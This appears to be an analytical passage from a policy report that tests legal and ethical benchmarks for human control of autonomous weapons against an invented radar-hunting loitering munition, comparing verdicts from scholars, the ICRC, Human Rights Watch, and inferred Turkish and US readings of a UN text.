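Delegates who will be arguing over "must" and "can" until 2028 could test each wording on a particular weapon. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) provides material for such exercises by cataloguing realistic situations in which armed forces could use autonomous weapons. The case below is invented and simpler than most real attacks.

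### The invented munition

An army wants to destroy the radars that guide enemy anti-aircraft missiles. It launches one loitering munition into a rural area under these conditions:

- The munition searches 40 square kilometres for up to 30 minutes.
- It looks for vehicles that match an air-defence radar profile, which combines a type of radar signal with a shape. The vehicles have crews aboard.
- A commander has approved the area, the time and the profile, but nobody has identified a particular vehicle.
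- When the munition finds a match, an operator sees it on video and has 15 seconds to veto the attack.
- The link fails for the last 10 minutes. The munition keeps searching and can attack without it, and the commander knew this before launch.
- The munition explodes on its target, so it can strike only once.

The closest real weapon is the Harpy, which also finds and attacks radars without supervision. Its newer version can search eighteen times as long. If this munition fails a benchmark because it attacks without supervision, the Harpy would fail it too.

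If the munition is equally likely to find a radar at any minute, a third of its strikes will come after the link has failed. While the link works, the operator has 15 seconds to object, compared with the four minutes that a proper check took in the time budget for target approvals. If a match appears ten seconds before the link fails, the operator has only ten seconds.

The description leaves out how many civilians are in the area, how often the software mistakes other vehicles for radars, and what the commander knew about either. Some benchmarks depend heavily on these facts, while others can be applied without them.

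### The verdicts

| Benchmark | Verdict | Reason, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's levels | Fail | Level 4 for 20 minutes, then level 5 |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules | Fail | No exception covers a search for occupied vehicles at level 4 or 5 |
| Article 36's four elements | Open | No threshold for "enough", and no facts about reliability or the commander's information |
| Horowitz and Scharre's components | Open | No facts about testing, training or what the commander knew |
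| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions | Likely fail | After minute 20, nothing in the system would respond to a civilian arriving beside the radar |
| Human Rights Watch's components | Likely fail | The operator has 15 seconds to deliberate, then no say at all |
| Boulanin and colleagues' controls | Open | No error rate, no facts about the area, and no figure for "reasonable certainty" |
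| Kwik's five elements | Open | No facts about the commander's awareness, and no settled position on live links |
| ICRC's proposed rules | Likely fail | The target is acceptable, but the munition keeps hunting when nobody can supervise it |
| Paragraph 36 of the 2026 report | Open | No agreement on whether people must be able to stop the weapon throughout |

Sharkey's benchmark requires the fewest facts. An assessor can grade the munition from its settings, without knowing whether any civilians are in the area. This makes the assessment quick and hard to manipulate, but the munition would get the same grade over a city as over a desert.

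Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the munition even during the first 20 minutes, when the link works, because they accept a human veto as sufficient control only for weapons that defend against objects. After that, the munition also lacks the human fail-safe that Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) require.

The four open verdicts from lists of criteria depend mainly on the software's error rate combined with the number of vehicles it examines. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for a radar vehicle, and that each mistake is independent. If the munition examines 50 trucks and finds no real radar, the chance that it will pick out at least one truck is about 40 per cent. If it examines five, the chance is about 5 per cent. A commander who knew only the error rate from a test report would not know which of these situations to expect.

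Answers to the questions Article 36 wrote for weapon reviews would provide most of the missing facts. An assessor would still have to decide whether a 5 per cent chance of attacking a civilian truck is low enough, and none of the four lists gives a threshold.

Of the unfavourable verdicts, the ICRC's is the closest to a pass, because the ICRC would allow attacks on military radars. It objects to the last ten minutes. The army might answer that supervision was not feasible behind a hill and that the munition disables itself at minute 30. Whether that is soon enough depends on how states would interpret "feasible".

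### Paragraph 36 as three parties read it

The munition falls within the definition in paragraph 25. Its commander has named a category of vehicle and left the munition to find one. According to the understanding In den Bosch read into the United Nations transcript, this does not take a weapon outside the definition. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had already stated that setting the target's parameters does not exclude a weapon.

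The operator's veto does not exclude the munition either, because it can attack without the operator. An earlier draft would instead have covered supervised weapons by including those that need only "nominal human input" after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported that wording as a guard against loopholes. Governments could have disagreed at length over whether a 15-second veto is nominal, but the capability test makes that argument unnecessary here.

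The assessment under paragraph 36 assumes that the final text kept the measures in the July draft, except for the reference to ethical considerations, which Human Rights Watch reported had been removed. The munition satisfies most of these measures. It has a responsible commander and limits on target type, area and time. It can strike only once, and only a human can change its mission. But people can deactivate it for only 20 of its 30 minutes. The three parties disagree about how much this matters. None has commented on this munition, so each verdict below is inferred from their other statements.

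**Turkey would probably accept the munition.** Its statement in the United Nations transcript allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised, and the commander authorised the area, the time and the profile, so losing the link would not in itself be a defect. This reading stretches the statement slightly, because Turkey's examples were navigation and self-protection, not choosing a vehicle to destroy. But Turkey introduced them with the word "including", so they are not a complete list.

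The attack would still have to comply with the law that already binds Turkey. That law may require less than other governments assume, because Turkey is not a party to the 1977 treaty and refused to treat the new text as evidence that the treaty's rules bind everyone. An assessor who relied on the treaty's duty to call off an attack would have to show that the duty binds Turkey in some other way.

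**The United States would probably accept it too,** but it would look more closely at what the commander decided. Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2025 the American delegation objected to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a new term that humanitarian law does not require. The delegation wanted the group to set out existing legal requirements and specific measures for implementing them. The later American proposal also allowed prior measures like the limits on this munition.

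The inference is weaker for the United States than for Turkey because it draws on comments about earlier drafts. It also assumes that the commander had good grounds to expect a lawful strike. A commander who launched the munition without checking whether the area contained a village would have no such grounds, and so would have made no judgment worth carrying out.

**Human Rights Watch would probably reject the munition.** The organisation urged delegates to retain the ability to deactivate the weapon, and no human has that ability for the last ten minutes. Even the first 20 minutes might fail, because it has treated very limited supervision as no supervision since 2012.

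Human Rights Watch's account of the final report supports the same reading. It wrote that the report "affirms that human control and judgment are required", restoring the word "human", which the negotiators had removed from in front of "control". Human Rights Watch (2025) had also told an earlier consultation that it has consistently called for meaningful human control over the use of force. Neither statement specifies that control must be continuous, so this part of the verdict is also inferred.

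The deactivation measure has more effect under Human Rights Watch's reading. If a munition that nobody can deactivate for a third of its flight satisfies the paragraph, it is hard to see what the measure adds. Turkey could reply that the measures are only examples, as Canada and Israel maintained.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how the verdicts change when only one fact changes. "Open" means a fact or threshold is missing, and bold marks a change from the original verdict.

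| Benchmark | Original case | Area of 4 square kilometres | No link at all | People as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fail | **Open** | Fail | Fail |
| Article 36 | Open | Open | Open | **Likely fail** |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Open | Open | Open | **Likely fail** |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Likely fail | Likely fail | Likely fail | Likely fail |
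| Human Rights Watch's components | Likely fail | Likely fail | Likely fail | **Banned** |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Open | Open | Open | **Likely fail** |
| Kwik | Open | Open | Open | **Likely fail** |
| ICRC's proposed rules | Likely fail | Likely fail | Likely fail | **Banned** |
| Paragraph 36, Turkey's reading (inferred) | Pass if lawful | Pass if lawful | Pass if lawful | Pass if lawful |
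| Paragraph 36, American reading (inferred) | Pass if lawful | Pass if lawful | Pass if lawful | Pass if lawful |
| Paragraph 36, Human Rights Watch's reading (inferred) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

**A smaller area** changes only one verdict outright, that of Amoroso and Tamburrini. They allow level 5 where the area and time are limited enough that the targeting decision can be traced to people, though they give no figure for either limit. If the commander knows that the only radar vehicle in the smaller area is an enemy one, launching the munition comes close to choosing that vehicle.

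Searching the smaller area also brings the munition closer to passing the four open lists, though by less than the tenfold reduction suggests. If traffic is spread evenly, a tenth of the area contains a tenth of the trucks at any moment. But trucks also drive in during the search, and their number depends on the length of the boundary, which shrinks only to about a third. If the larger search would meet 50 trucks, the smaller one would meet between 5 and 16. With the same error rate, the chance of selecting a civilian truck falls from about 40 per cent to between 5 and 15 per cent.

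The commander's information also goes out of date faster. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a square of 4 square kilometres in under two and a half minutes, so the traffic inside it could change completely several times during the ten minutes without a link.

Removing the link changes no verdict, even though much of the debate concerns the ability to intervene. Sharkey had already rejected the munition with its veto, as had Amoroso and Tamburrini, and Horowitz and Scharre never required a veto. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and on Human Rights Watch's reading of paragraph 36, the problem now lasts for 30 minutes instead of 10. The ICRC's objection grows stronger, because the original munition shows that a link was feasible for at least 20 minutes.

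A 15-second veto that works for two-thirds of the flight therefore earns the army very little credit. It could even do some harm if the commander accepts a riskier area because they expect the operator to catch mistakes. A commander who knows there is no link has to plan without one from the start.

**Making people the target** changes the most verdicts. If the profile now matches anyone carrying a rifle, it may match wounded soldiers, soldiers about to surrender, and farmers guarding their animals. The four open lists all rely in some way on the commander knowing what the weapon will do in the circumstances, and no commander can know 30 minutes ahead who in 40 square kilometres will be trying to surrender. Better recognition software could weaken this objection only if it recognised surrender as well as rifles.

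The ICRC and Human Rights Watch would ban this version whatever its error rate. Paragraph 36 would not change, because it limits the type of target but does not exclude people. Human Rights Watch told delegates that adding a ban on such weapons could wait for negotiations. On 3 December, after the review conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again argued that the world urgently needs a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Turkey and the United States could still accept the munition under paragraph 36 if its use were lawful, but that condition is now much harder to meet.

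The army could improve the original munition and give up less by making it abandon the search when the link fails. This would remove the ICRC's main objection and the clearest ground for rejecting it on Human Rights Watch's reading. Sharkey and Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject it, because a veto is not enough for them in this kind of attack. The army would lose a third of its search time, and the enemy would learn that jamming the link makes the munition leave. Commanders will object most to the enemy learning this, because they expect jamming around air defences.

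### Facts, criteria or readings

To see where the disagreements come from, suppose investigators fill in every missing fact and all of them favour the army. The area is desert, and patrols have confirmed that no civilians are there or can reach it within the half-hour. The munition has made no mistakes in thousands of realistic trials, and the commander knew all this before launch.

The munition would then probably pass the four open lists, so the missing facts had mattered more there than the missing thresholds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would also be easier to meet, though the munition would still not detect that a radar crew was trying to surrender. Turkey and the United States would have what they need to pass it.

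Sharkey would still reject the munition, and so would Amoroso and Tamburrini, because nobody chose or approved the particular vehicle. Horowitz and Scharre would accept it because the commander knew enough to expect a lawful result. They disagree about criteria, so further testing of the munition could not resolve the dispute.

The dispute over paragraph 36 looks different because all three parties start from the same text. Austria warned the conference's preparatory committee about this kind of outcome and called for legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Drafters could remove the ambiguity about the munition by specifying, for example, that people must be able to deactivate a weapon "throughout its operation". Turkey would then have to accept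 a requirement it has said the text does not contain, or block the text. The different readings therefore largely reflect a disagreement about criteria that the governments left unresolved to reach consensus.
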